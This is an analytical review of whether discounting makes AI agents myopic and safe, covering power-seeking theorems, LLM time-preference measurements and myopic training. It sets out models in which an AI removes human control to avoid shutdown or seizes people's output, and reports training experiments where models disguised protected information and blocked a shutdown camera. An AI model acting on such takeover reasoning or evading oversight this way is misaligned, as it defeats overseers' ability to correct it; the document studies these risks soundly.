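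Bounded utility has a drawback as well. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that every theory of risky choice must be reckless, timid or non-transitive. A reckless theory recommends giving up any sure thing for a tiny chance of something enormously better, as the fanatical agent does. A timid theory allows an agent to pass up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. The agent that maximises S/(S+1000) is timid. If it is certain of a total of 999,000 units, it will refuse any gamble with a 0.2% chance of leaving it with nothing, however large the prize. Timidity may be a defect in a theory of rationality, but it does not make the agent impatient.

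### How far ahead a finite sum looks

An agent with a finite future can still be far-sighted. If it sums its rewards over a very long future, it gives the last period as much weight as the first, which no agent with γ below 1 does. The table below compares an agent that counts the next million periods equally with three discounters. The final column shows Hutter's measure of the effective horizon, the number of periods that carry half of the total weight.

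| Agent | Weight after 1,000 periods | Weight after 100,000 periods | Weight in the millionth period | Periods carrying half the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum over 1,000,000 periods | 1 | 1 | 1 | 500,000 |
| γ = 0.999 | 0.37 | Practically 0 | Practically 0 | 693 |
| γ = 0.99999 | 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.00005 | About 69,000 |
| γ = 0.999999 | 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.37 | About 693,000 |

The most patient discounter in the table still values rewards after the millionth period, while the summing agent ignores them, so the later half of the discounter's weight begins further ahead. But for any γ below 1, a long enough deadline reverses that order. With a deadline of a billion periods, half of the summing agent's weight lies more than 500 million periods ahead.

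The agent with a deadline of a million periods would give up 1,000 units now to gain 0.002 units in each later period, because the gains add up to about 2,000 units. The agent with γ = 0.999 values the same gains at about 2 units, so it would refuse. If an AI's future is long but finite, the impatience theorems give it no reason to discount, and it will then make almost any sacrifice now for a slightly larger gain at any time before the end.

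## Small discount rates and long-run instrumental goals

If a capable AI satisfies the axioms for constant discounting, the first three premises of the inference to myopia hold, and the AI discounts future rewards with some γ below 1. The inference still needs premise 4, that discounting agents are myopic, and premise 5, that myopic agents do not pursue long-run instrumental goals. Premise 4 fails because the axioms allow γ to be arbitrarily close to 1. Premise 5 is closer to the truth, but an agent that cares little about the distant future may still have reasons to seize power soon.

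### No axiom sets the rate

The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1−γ), and those after the first N periods add up to γᴺ/(1−γ). The share of the total weight after the first N periods is therefore γᴺ.

For any N, setting γ = 0.99^(1/N) gives γᴺ = 0.99, so 99% of the agent's weight lies after the first N periods. This γ is about 0.99999 for N = 1,000 and about 0.99999999 for N = 1,000,000, both below 1, as Bleichrodt and colleagues' axioms require. So an agent can satisfy every axiom and still give 99% of its weight to the long run, however many periods away we think the long run begins.

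Like every discounter, this agent is tail-insensitive, but when N = 1,000, 99% of its weight is spread over roughly the first 458,000 periods.

The axioms also allow very impatient agents. With γ = 0.01^(1/N), 99% of the weight lies within the first N periods. For N = 10, γ is about 0.63. However, the axioms exclude γ = 0, the value that AI safety researchers equate with myopia. An agent with γ = 0 violates stationarity because it is indifferent between any two streams that start with the same reward, even if it would strictly prefer one continuation to the other once the first period was over.

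In any finite decision process, an agent whose discount factor γ is close enough to 1 can behave exactly like an agent with γ = 1, because by Blackwell's theorem the two can share an optimal policy.

### When preparation pays

A simple model of investment shows how much discounting affects instrumental goals. An agent receives one unit of reward per period. It can give up all its reward for d periods in order to multiply its reward in every later period by k, for instance by building more machines. Without the investment, its stream is worth 1/(1−γ). With the investment, the stream is worth kγᵈ/(1−γ). The agent therefore invests when

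k · γᵈ > 1.

With a yearly discount rate r, this means k must exceed (1+r)ᵈ. The table gives the required k for ten years of preparation, both for an agent that gives up all its reward during that time and for one that gives up only a tenth. The last column shows how long an agent would give up all its reward for a thousandfold gain.

| Discount rate | Required k, giving up all reward for 10 years | Required k, giving up a tenth for 10 years | Longest preparation for k = 1,000 |
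|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 1.1 | 1.01 | 694 years |
| 10% a year | 2.6 | 1.16 | 72 years |
| 50% a year | 58 | 6.7 | 17 years |
| 100% a year | 1,024 | 103 | 10 years |

A discount rate of 1% a year hardly affects whether an agent pursues a ten-year plan. A rate of 100% a year rules out most such plans, though the agent would still spend almost ten years preparing for a thousandfold gain. If the preparation might fail and leave the agent with nothing, the gain needed to justify it is inversely proportional to the chance of success, so a 50% chance of failure doubles it.

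In *Why wait?*, Tannira and Bettencourt (2026) derive a general rule that covers this model. An agent should wait as long as the reward's growth rate exceeds the discount rate, and collect the reward when the two rates become equal.

The discount rate therefore determines when an agent stops accumulating resources and starts using them. If growth never slows enough, the agent postpones their use indefinitely.

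### The length of a period

A discount factor has no practical meaning until we know how long a period lasts, and the theorems don't specify this. An agent with a constant discount factor of 0.99 per second also has a constant, much smaller factor per hour, and it satisfies the axioms either way.

| γ = 0.99 per | Effective horizon | Weight left after an hour | Weight left after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
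| Second | 100 seconds | 0.0000000000000002 | Practically 0 |
| Minute | 100 minutes | 0.55 | Practically 0 |
| Day | 100 days | 0.9996 | 0.026 |
| Year | 100 years | 0.999999 | 0.99 |

The agent with γ = 0.99 per second would spend a minute to double its later rewards, but not an hour to multiply them by a trillion. It is myopic in the safety researchers' sense for nearly every purpose. The agent with γ = 0.99 per year would spend decades to double its later rewards. The axioms allow both agents, so they don't predict whether an agent will be myopic.

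We can't conclude that a γ extremely close to 1 is improbable just because such values occupy a tiny part of the range from 0 to 1. The size of that part depends on the unit of time. If every yearly factor between 0 and 1 is equally likely, there is a 50% chance that the agent gives rewards a year away at least half the weight of immediate ones. If every daily factor is equally likely, the chance is about 0.2%. The axioms provide no basis for choosing between these assumptions.

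For an AI, a period might be an action, a generated word or a whole task. If its discount factor γ is fixed per action and new hardware lets it act a thousand times faster, its effective horizon becomes a thousand times shorter in calendar time. This makes no difference to preparation that speeds up equally, such as writing software. But a factory that still takes two years to build now takes a thousand times as many actions, so the AI may no longer think it worth building.

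The people who train AI systems choose both the step and the discount factor γ. Tannira and Bettencourt observe that reinforcement learning researchers mostly treat γ as a setting chosen for computational convenience. We also can't infer from γ how far ahead a trained system effectively plans because, as Pitis showed, suitable rewards can make the same policy optimal for any γ below 1.

### What theorems about power-seeking assume

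The investment model concerns one agent with one opportunity, whereas theorems about power-seeking concern what would be best for agents with many different goals. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) studies finite decision processes and defines a state's power as how well an agent could do from that state, averaged over a range of possible reward functions. Suppose that each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. A shutdown state that the agent can never leave then has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. A state where the agent can either stay or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

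These two figures are the same for every γ, because the definition rescales the total reward to allow for discounting. But the probability that an agent does best by seeking power can depend heavily on γ. In a small example of the same kind, an agent can shut down and receive that state's reward forever, or stay on. If it stays on, it passes through m other states, one per step, and then settles in the best of nine. With random rewards as before, the probability that staying on is better works out at

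1/2 + 0.4γᵐ.

| γ | Options 1 step away | Options 10 steps away | Options 100 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 86% | 64% | 50% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 86% | 65% |
| Approaching 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |

An agent with γ = 0 compares only the next two rewards, so it has no general tendency to avoid shutdown, as Turner and colleagues observe about their own example. For any other γ, the tendency depends on how far away the extra options are. An effective horizon of 10 steps is enough to produce a strong tendency if the agent can use those options immediately, but not if they are 100 steps away.

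Some of Turner and colleagues' results hold for every γ from 0 to 1, but they require the larger set of options to contain an exact copy of the smaller one, and such copies are rare in realistic environments. Under this condition, if we assign any reward function's rewards to the states in every possible order, at least as many orders favour keeping more options open as favour the alternative. The theorems that apply more widely, including the one about avoiding shutdown, assume agents that maximise their long-run average reward, which the paper treats as the case γ = 1.

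Part of this also holds for agents that discount future reward. Turner and colleagues' measure of power varies continuously with γ, so an action that leads to strictly more power at γ = 1 also does so when γ is close enough to 1. They left it to future work to show that such actions also tend to be optimal. For any one reward function, Blackwell's theorem implies that if every policy with the highest average reward avoids shutdown, so does every optimal policy of a sufficiently patient discounter. Turner and colleagues' claim that patient agents would accumulate resources at others' expense remains a conjecture.

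Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, adapt these theorems to agents that learn a goal in training and then meet a new situation where they can shut down. They assume the goal is chosen at random from all those that fit the agent's behaviour in training. If the agent can reach n suitable states other than shutdown, it avoids shutdown under at least n/(n+1) of these goals. A state is suitable if the agent can keep returning to it often enough that the discounted number of visits exceeds 1.

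Under this condition, a state that the agent can stay in forever counts only if it is one step away when γ = 0.5, up to 22 steps away when γ = 0.9, and up to 459 steps away when γ = 0.99. A more patient agent therefore has more reasons to stay on. Krakovna and Kramar list a high discount factor among their simplifying assumptions. They also count the reward for shutting down only once, while the agent can collect the reward of a suitable state repeatedly, which favours staying on.

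*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) does not use a discount factor. Tarsney objects that earlier theorems assume a particular kind of goal, a discounted sum of rewards, and instead considers agents that make a finite series of choices and care only about the final outcome. An agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. Tarsney proves that if one position offers every option that another does and more, an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely to choose it. If the position widens the agent's options in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it, and will accept some small risk of a bad outcome to get there.

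Discounting can re-enter through the utilities of the outcomes. If an outcome is a complete history, an agent can value it by its discounted sum of rewards. Power it can gain without sacrifice or risk is then still worth having, but how much the agent will give up or risk for power depends on the discount factor γ. For example, an agent that can double its rewards after ten years of preparation would accept up to a 45% risk of losing everything if it discounts at 1% a year. At 10% a year, it would decline to prepare even if there were no risk.

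Tarsney's argument also assumes that swapping the utilities of two outcomes yields an equally likely set of goals. If we know that an agent discounts heavily, we can't assume this for outcomes whose benefits arrive at different times. The theorem therefore shows that a tendency to seek power doesn't depend on the agent maximizing a discounted sum of rewards, but not that the tendency is equally strong at every discount rate.

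### Doubts that have little to do with discounting

Several philosophers doubt that advanced AI would seek power even if it were patient. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, imagines a superintelligent agent with randomly chosen desires and asks which choices those desires would make rational. In a single decision between two acts, the desires are as likely to favour one as the other. With more options or a series of decisions, Gallow finds biases towards leaving less to chance, preserving one's desires and having more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival or acquiring resources, and concludes that the biases he does find are at best weak evidence for catastrophe.

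None of these results uses a discount factor. Gallow also distinguishes between what would be useful to have and what is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one, given the time it would take and the chance of failure. Impatience strengthens this objection by making the delay matter more, but it applies to a patient agent too.

Delay does matter in one of Gallow's examples. An agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to acquire advanced technology or hoard resources, because doing so would only make its user wait longer. But this urgency is part of the goal, so it is little evidence of the agent's general time preference. The agent also has only one delivery to make, so it has no later rewards that an investment could increase. An agent that had to supply a city with milk for decades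 would have much more reason to invest in technology and resources.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* raises three objections to Turner and colleagues' argument, none of which depends on γ. One is that avoiding shutdown is a much weaker goal than disempowering humanity. Many people find money useful but wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because they also care about other things. To disempower humanity, an AI would likewise have to want power enough to outweigh everything else it values.

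Another objection is that designers might easily remove the incentive to avoid shutdown. Suppose they replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting different sheep, which the agent can never leave. By Turner and colleagues' reasoning, most reward functions would then favour entering the network, whatever the discount factor, which would give designers a simple safeguard. But if a sophisticated agent would regard all these states as much the same, then counting states was a poor guide to its behaviour even with a single shutdown state.

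The third objection is that we can learn little about an agent's actual values from what most rearrangements of those values would favour. Training does not assign values to outcomes at random, so a well-trained agent could have harmless values without being lucky. Krakovna and Kramar partly answer this by considering only goals that fit the training, but they still assume a random choice among those goals.

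Power-seeking theorems also have limits that don't come from discounting. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an undiscounted example (γ = 1) in which one action leads to more power than another (3/4 against 2/3) but is only half as likely to be optimal. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will prefer. In a case with ten possible outcomes, one position might let the agent rule out any one outcome of its choice, leaving the other nine equally likely. Another might let it raise the probability of any one outcome to 25%, leaving the rest at about 8% each. An agent that cares only about avoiding one outcome prefers the first position, while an agent that cares only about achieving one outcome prefers the second. Tarsney expects the tendency to seek power to be a better guide to an AI's behavior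 when the AI has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, because that would serve almost any goal.

If these sceptics are right, advanced AI may be safer than many people fear, but discounting would not be the reason, because their arguments would also apply to an agent that does not discount at all (γ = 1).

### Whether impatience makes an agent safer

Impatience weakens an agent's incentive to pursue dangerous long-term plans. An agent that discounts at 100% a year, for example, will rarely spend a decade secretly building up resources. But impatience also makes the agent care less about what it loses later by acting now.

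In Saklakov's model of an AI that can permanently remove human control, the agent does not need to be very patient to benefit from doing so. If it gives up only one step's reward to make the move, and humans would otherwise shut it down with probability p at each step, removing control is the better choice when γ is above 1/(1+√p). For p = 1%, the threshold is about 0.91, an effective horizon of only 11 steps. If the agent gives up a further ten steps' reward, the threshold rises to about 0.975. A higher risk of shutdown lowers these thresholds.

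In this model, if the move is worth making, it is best to make it immediately, because waiting only exposes the agent to further risk of shutdown. This conclusion relies on Saklakov's assumption that the move is certain to succeed no matter when the agent makes it. If preparation improves the chance of success, patient and impatient agents may act at different times.

Suppose an AI receives one unit of reward per year. If it tries to take control and succeeds, its reward rises tenfold permanently, and if it fails, it receives no further reward. An attempt now has a 20% chance of success, but waiting ten years, while still collecting the usual reward, raises the chance to 90%. The table compares the value of these two plans with that of never trying, which is set to 1.

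| Discount rate | Try now | Try in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 2 | 8.2 |
| 10% a year | 2 | 4.1 |
| 50% a year | 2 | 1.1 |
| 100% a year | 2 | 1.01 |

If the AI's discount rate is above about 23% a year, it tries now. Impatience leads it to do so only if an early attempt is better than doing nothing and the reward for success comes quickly. With a 5% chance of success, no agent in the table would try now. If the tenfold reward began only ten years after a successful attempt, with no reward in between, an agent with a discount rate of 10% or more would not try now either.

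Impatience can also make an AI treat people worse once it has power over them. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) models a superintelligence that people can neither punish nor escape. It can take a moderate share T of what they produce in every period, or it can seize S at once, after which people produce less and it gets only s per period. It seizes S if its discount factor is below (S−T)/(S−s).

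For example, let T = 4, S = 10 and s = 1, which puts the threshold at 2/3. With γ = 0.5, seizing everything is worth 11 units and taking a regular share is worth 8. With γ = 0.9, seizing everything is worth 19 and taking a regular share is worth 40, so the AI leaves people enough to go on producing. If a period is a year, an AI with γ = 0.99 per day falls far below the threshold. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires a myopic AI that people can neither punish nor escape. He expects a superintelligence to be patient, since a digital system has no natural lifespan.

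Patience protects people here only as long as the AI needs human output. But a patient AI also has more reason to build machines that replace human workers. If building them means going d periods without income and then earning twice as much as before, the AI builds them when 2γᵈ > 1. Once it has them, it loses little by seizing everything else.

Impatient agents may also neglect harm that builds up slowly. Tannira and Bettencourt point out that a discounter postpones a loss for as long as the loss grows more slowly than the discount rate, and they compare the result to runaway debt. Suppose an AI would lose 100 units by repairing some damage today, and the loss grows by 5% a year. In 50 years it will be about 1,150 units. An AI that discounts at 10% a year counts that future loss as only about 10 units today, so it puts off the repair. An AI that discounts at 1% a year counts it as about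 700 units, so it repairs the damage now.

An early attempt to take control might still be less dangerous than a late one. In the example above, the impatient AI fails four times out of five, and people who survive the attempt can learn from it. The patient AI fails only one time in ten, but it first spends ten years doing its ordinary work, which gives people time to discover its goals and correct them.

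## Time preference in trained AI systems

The axioms do not determine how much an AI discounts the future, so that depends on how people build and train it. Researchers have begun to measure discounting, mostly by asking language models to choose between money now and more money later. In most of the available comparisons, newer and larger models are more willing to wait, which is the opposite of what we would expect if greater capability brought greater impatience. However, the money in these comparisons is hypothetical and usually someone else's.

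### Money now or more money later

The most systematic comparison comes from Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026), in *EconEvals*. They told each model that it was choosing for a user between $100 immediately and a larger sum after one month, six months, one year or five years. They repeated every choice 20 times, swapping the order of the options in half the trials, and estimated the yearly interest rate that best fitted the model's choices. At a rate of 5%, for example, a model would refuse $104 in a year but accept $106.

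The 16 models, released between May 2024 and November 2025, had rates from 3.8% for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table shows some older and newer models from three developers.

| Model | All delays | 1 month | 1 year | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.4% | 12.2% | 9.9% | 12.6% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.3% | 5.8% | 5.1% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.4% | 12.4% | 7.3% | 5.6% |
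| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.4% | 6.8% | 5.3% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 11.3% | 24.8% | 12.0% | 9.0% |
| GPT-4o | 6.7% | 12.7% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5 | 4.9% | 5.4% | 4.7% | 4.9% |

Most of the newer models are more patient than their predecessors, and their choices fit a single discount rate more closely. The exception, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, was the least patient model at most delays but did best on two of the three business benchmarks in the same work. Capability does not seem to determine the discount rate.

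The rates appear to be fairly stable properties of the models. When Fish and colleagues gave the user one of 36 names, the choice of model explained 97.9% of the variation in rates, and the name had no significant effect.

But a stable discount rate need not be a pure time preference. In one trial, Gemini 3 Pro Preview took $100 now over $105 in a month, citing reasons that a perfectly patient agent could also give, including the risk that the payer would default, the chance that the user would forget to claim the money, and the trouble of keeping track of it for a month.

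Even an agent with no time preference (γ = 1) should discount money at the rate it could earn by investing it. Most of the measured discount rates are close to returns an ordinary saver might hope for, so a model with no time preference of its own could produce them by giving its user sensible financial advice.

Even if we treat these rates as pure time preference, they are far from myopic. Rates of 3.8% and 11.4% a year correspond to effective horizons of about 27 and 10 years. In the investment model described earlier, an agent with the lower rate would give up all its reward for ten years to make its later rewards 1.5 times as large, and an agent with the higher rate would do so to triple them.

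### Comparisons with people

Earlier models looked much less patient. In *LLM economicus?*, Ross, Kim and Lo (2024) asked models of the GPT-4 generation to choose between up to $1,000 now and $1,000 after a delay of one month to 50 years. Every model they could test this way discounted more steeply than people do.

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, used a standard 27-item questionnaire and found that language models discounted delayed rewards less than people did. They fitted a hyperbolic curve, in which a reward after a delay of t days has the weight 1/(1+kt). People had a k of about 0.013, and the language models' values were three to eight times lower.

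We can't conclude from these two results that models went from less patient than people to more patient, because the questions, models and human samples differed. The comparison within *EconEvals* is better evidence of a trend, since every model answered the same questions.

The measured rate also depends heavily on the test. If k is per day, as is usual for this questionnaire, a value three to eight times lower than the human one makes $100 now worth about as much as $160 to $260 in a year. That is patient compared with the human result on the questionnaire, but far less patient than the rates of 4% to 11% in *EconEvals* imply. Differences between the models may explain some of the gap, since the questionnaire results include small models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

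### The shape of the discount curve

A further theorem by Koopmans implies a constant discount factor, so value falls exponentially with delay. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether language models discount this way. They asked models to choose between $1,000 now and various sums after 1 to 60 months, worked out how steeply each model devalued later money, and fitted both an exponential and a hyperbolic curve. They left out models whose answers were too inconsistent to produce a curve.

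A hyperbola fitted GPT-4o's choices closely, while an exponential curve fitted them poorly. Across models, the hyperbolic fit improved with scale and the exponential fit got worse. We would expect the reverse if greater capability made preferences conform to the axioms for constant discounting. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that larger models give considerable weight to the future, because a hyperbola flattens out at long delays. But we can't infer the weight from the shape alone, since a hyperbola can also fall very steeply at first.

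A curve of this shape can also come from a constant discount rate combined with a fixed cost of waiting. Fish and colleagues suggest something similar to explain why their models tended to show the highest rates at a delay of one month. Suppose an agent discounts at a constant 5% a year but also wants 65 cents for the inconvenience of any delay at all. The rates its choices would imply are very close to those of GPT-4o:

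| | 1 month | 6 months | 1 year | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, measured | 12.7% | 6.4% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| Constant 5% plus 65 cents | 12.7% | 6.3% | 5.6% | 5.1% |

The 65 cents matter a great deal over one month, when interest at 5% is only 42 cents, but very little over five years. GPT-4o may not reason this way, but the arithmetic shows that a falling rate is weak evidence of hyperbolic preferences.

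GPT-5's discount rates hardly change with delay, staying between 4.7% and 5.4%. In this test, it comes closer to constant discounting than the older GPT-4o, whereas *Utility Engineering* found that larger models moved further from it. Neither result shows that models become less patient as they improve.

### Choices that do not fit any discount rate

A discounter should require a larger premium for a longer delay, but some models do not show this pattern. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) varied both the delay, up to 180 days, and the extra payment for waiting. Qwen3-4B, a small model that reasoned before answering, required a smaller premium for longer delays. Most of the other models, including versions of Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3, also lacked the expected pattern. The larger Qwen3-8B was the clearest exception.

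These results are particularly relevant to the inference to myopia because Tak and colleagues also tested four axioms of rational choice: completeness, transitivity, continuity over lotteries and independence. Models that reasoned before answering satisfied these axioms more often than models that did not. Yet several of the reasoning models still made disorderly choices over time, so greater coherence in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense did not ensure regular discounting, at least in models of this size.

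*Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on eight choices between a sum in one week and 20 cents in four weeks. The earlier sum started at 20 cents and fell by a cent with each question, and the model had to name the first question at which it would wait. The study also tested whether the models' answers shifted accordingly when they were told to be future-oriented or present-oriented.

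Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini, the two models in the sample built for reasoning, shifted substantially in the direction the prompt called for. Both also leaned towards later rewards when told to act as an AI or a finance minister, and towards earlier ones when told to imagine a national disaster. The prompt could therefore largely set these two models' time preference. GPT-4o sometimes discounted more when told to be future-oriented. Grok-3 and Gemma gave the same answer in every trial, while the smaller Llama model's answers varied widely.

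The amounts in this test are too far apart to detect ordinary discount rates. Waiting three weeks for 20 cents instead of 19 earns about 5%, equivalent to more than 140% a year, so anyone with a lower discount rate should wait from the second question onwards. In one run, DeepSeek's model waited only once the earlier payment had fallen to 14 cents, which implies a rate of tens of thousands of per cent a year. That rate is unlikely to measure the same thing as the 4% to 11% in *EconEvals*.

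Rios-Sialer and colleagues added deadlines to prompts that offered a choice between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years. When the deadline was one to five years away, only the smaller sum could arrive in time, but Qwen3-4B still chose the larger sum about half the time. Its choices mostly followed the order in which the options appeared, so they don't show extreme patience. Of the 30 models tested, only leading commercial ones, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Claude models, chose the sum that could arrive in time at least 95% of the time. The smaller Claude models did so using a simple rule that failed at longer horizons.

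### Changing time preference inside a model

The same researchers looked for the source of Qwen3-4B's time preference inside the network. A language model processes text through a series of layers. The researchers swapped internal activity between prompts to see which layers changed the model's choice. This and three other methods pointed to layers 17 to 35, the later half of the network. Within these layers, the model represents time horizons in order, from seconds to centuries. Where the user's message ends and the answer begins, it converts this information into a preference for the earlier or the later option.

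The researchers then added a fixed pattern of activity to one of the model's layers. In the most effective setting, this multiplied the model's relative odds of preferring a long-term completion by about 3.4. Reversing the pattern pushed the model towards short-term answers. In open-ended writing, the model's advice shifted between dealing with immediate problems and planning strategically. Stronger interventions made the text worse.

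Rios-Sialer and colleagues call the evidence for steering suggestive, and it covers one small model and one kind of financial choice. The layers they identified also carry unrelated information, such as how reliable a chain of reasoning has been so far. Still, a developer who can move a model's time preference in either direction does not have to accept the one training produces.

### What choices about a user's money leave out

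An assistant that chooses for a user should try to follow the user's preferences. If it recommends $100 now because most people would want it, the choice reflects the model's estimate of what people prefer. Several models in the 20-cent test gave this kind of explanation when the researchers asked about their answers. DeepSeek's model answered that it had no personal preferences and no use for money, and had estimated what a typical person would do. When asked why it had given different answers to the same questions, it replied that both fell within the normal human range. Qwen's model gave a similar explanation.

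A model's account of its own answers may be inaccurate, but these results could plausibly come from imitating human writing. Language models learn from large amounts of it, including research on discounting, and Ross, Kim and Lo could not rule out that their models had memorised similar experiments. They also acknowledge that their design assumes a model would act as it says it would.

An AI agent's own goals might weight time quite differently from the advice it gives. A coding agent may recommend a modest discount rate for a user's savings while giving full weight to whether a program works at the end of a week-long project and no weight to what happens afterwards. Neither weighting could be inferred from its choices about the savings. Pitis's theorem shows that even an agent with γ = 0 can act far-sightedly if its rewards already reflect later consequences.

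Questions about an AI's own future are slightly more relevant to the inference to myopia. Mazeika and colleagues asked models how they valued outcomes in which their present preferences would later be reversed. Larger models were more opposed to having strongly held preferences reversed. They also tended to reject outcomes that would give an AI coercive power, but their attitudes towards other kinds of power showed no trend with model size. Like the choices about money, these are stated preferences, and the researchers stress that they do not show models actively resisting changes to their preferences.

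### Better forecasts make an agent more patient

The economists Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson showed how an agent with no time preference can still appear to discount future rewards. Their agent cares equally about all dates, but it estimates future rewards with errors that are larger for more distant rewards. It therefore combines each estimate with its prior expectation, giving the prior more weight when the estimate is less reliable.

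Suppose the agent expects a reward of zero on average before it looks into any particular opportunity. If the variance of its forecasting errors grows in proportion to the delay t, it should multiply an estimated reward by

1/(1+αt),

where α is the variance of the error per period of delay divided by the variance of the rewards themselves. This is the formula for hyperbolic discounting, but it comes entirely from caution about noisy forecasts.

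Suppose an agent with no time preference must choose between 10 units now and an estimated 15 units in ten periods. If α = 0.1, it values the later reward at half the estimate, 7.5 units, and takes the 10. If better forecasting reduces α to 0.02, it values the later reward at 12.5 units and waits, though it still has no time preference.

This mechanism suggests that more capable AI will usually act more patiently, because it will predict better. It also makes an AI's observed impatience weaker evidence about its goals. An AI may ignore a distant opportunity today because it is unsure whether the opportunity is real, and a better forecaster with the same goals might pursue it.

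This effect has limits. However intelligent an agent is, it cannot fully predict a chaotic system, so some noise will remain. The direction of the effect also depends on the agent's prior expectation. An agent that expects distant opportunities to be excellent will rely more on that expectation when its evidence is poor, and so overvalue a mediocre opportunity.

### Patient agents can accumulate the wealth

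Competition may also favour patience. In 1980, Robert Becker modelled an economy in which households differ in how much they discount the future and cannot borrow against their future wages. In its long-run steady state, the most patient household owns all the capital and the others live on their wages.

Suppose one household discounts at 2% a year and another at 5%. As long as capital earns more than 2%, the patient household keeps saving, which adds to the capital stock and lowers the return. Once the return falls to 2%, the other household no longer finds capital worth holding, so it spends what it has.

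Lawrence Blume and David Easley extended this kind of reasoning to uncertain markets in 2006. Traders there can insure against every possible event, and total resources stay within fixed limits. In the simplest version, a trader's long-run success depends on

ln γ − D,

where D measures how far its beliefs are from the true probabilities. Traders with the highest value survive, and everyone else's share of consumption shrinks towards zero.

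For example, suppose two traders bet on a fair coin in every period. One has γ = 0.999 but thinks the chance of heads is 60%, and scores about −0.021. The other has γ = 0.99 and correct beliefs, and scores about −0.010, so it ends up with the wealth despite being less patient. If the first trader corrects its beliefs, its score rises to −0.001 and it ends up with the wealth instead. Patience therefore helps most when combined with accurate forecasts, which capable AIs are likely to have.

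Blume and Easley also show that these results can fail when traders cannot insure against every event. A greater obstacle to applying them to AI is that AI systems generally do not own their earnings or reinvest them for their own purposes. Developers and customers decide which systems to copy, and they may prefer one that stops when its task is finished. But if AI agents came to control capital independently, the market would favour the patient ones. Proponents of coherence arguments cite competition as one reason to expect coherent agents. In these models, competition among agents that are already coherent favours those with higher discount factors.

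### Training on long tasks and on single steps

Training that rewards the final result of a long task teaches a system to give weight to later outcomes. A coding agent rewarded only when its program passes its tests has to learn which early decisions lead to success much later. Heavy discounting would undermine this learning. With a discount factor (γ) of 0.99 per token (the unit of text in which a model writes), a result 10,000 tokens away has practically no weight, whereas with γ = 0.9999 it keeps about 37% of its weight.

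Customers want agents that can complete long projects, so developers have a strong commercial reason to train them on long tasks. Because the reward usually stops when the task ends, however, this training teaches the system to value the result of an hour's or a week's work, and gives it no direct reason to value anything that happens later.

MONA, the single-step training method of Farquhar and colleagues, deliberately takes the opposite approach. Each step earns its immediate reward plus the overseer's estimate of how much the step has improved future prospects. A later success cannot reinforce an earlier step.

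The purpose is to prevent strategies that the overseer does not understand. If a step prepares for a later trick, the overseer has no reason to approve of it, and the step earns no reward if the trick succeeds. The step probably also lowers the immediate reward, so training discourages it. Cheating within a single step remains possible, but Farquhar and colleagues consider it easier to deal with.

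The MONA paper reports two experiments besides the one in which a model learned to write trivial tests for its own programs. In one, ordinary reinforcement learning taught a model reviewing loan applications to pass on an applicant's nationality in disguised form to a later step, where using it earned more reward. In the other, a simulated robot learned to block a camera that was supposed to stop it after it had moved one box. Training with MONA instead prevented both behaviours.

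These experiments show that myopic training can work but takes deliberate effort. The systems trained in the ordinary way learned multi-step strategies that no one had asked for. Developers who use MONA also lose any useful plan whose value the overseer cannot recognise in advance. A developer under competitive pressure might not accept that loss, particularly as models become better than their overseers at judging what will work.

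### Whether long-term thinking brings long-term caring

The length of task that an AI can complete is separate from how much it values later outcomes. The research organisation METR measures task length by how long skilled people would need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. A model that improves from one-hour tasks to one-day tasks can keep track of a longer plan and recover from more mistakes, but its discount factor need not have risen.

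An agent could complete a month-long project without caring about anything that happens after the deadline. Another might care deeply about the next century but lose track of its plans after ten minutes. The first would look more far-sighted in a test of ability, but the second would become much more dangerous if its abilities improved.

Contributors to online forums on AI safety disagree about how often AI systems that can plan far ahead will also care about the distant future. Those who expect them to care argue that goals rarely have a time limit. A system that learns to make a company succeed during a week of training may simply want the company to succeed, and keep wanting that in later years. To plan well, it needs concepts of distant outcomes, and its goals can then easily apply to those outcomes. Developers may also deliberately train agents to manage projects for years.

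Opponents reply that a system can predict the distant future without caring about it. A climate model projects the climate of the next century but has no preferences about it, and an AI can write a sound thirty-year pension plan while caring only about whether the user approves of it today. Training also works against longer-term goals to some extent, because a system that gives up reward in the current task for something later scores worse, which makes that behaviour less common.

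This reply is strongest when long-term goals lead a system to sacrifice performance during training. A system that cares about the distant future might instead perform well so that it will be used more widely and have more influence later. Training would then not select against the long-term goal, but it would not particularly favor it either, since a system that cared only about the current task would score just as well.

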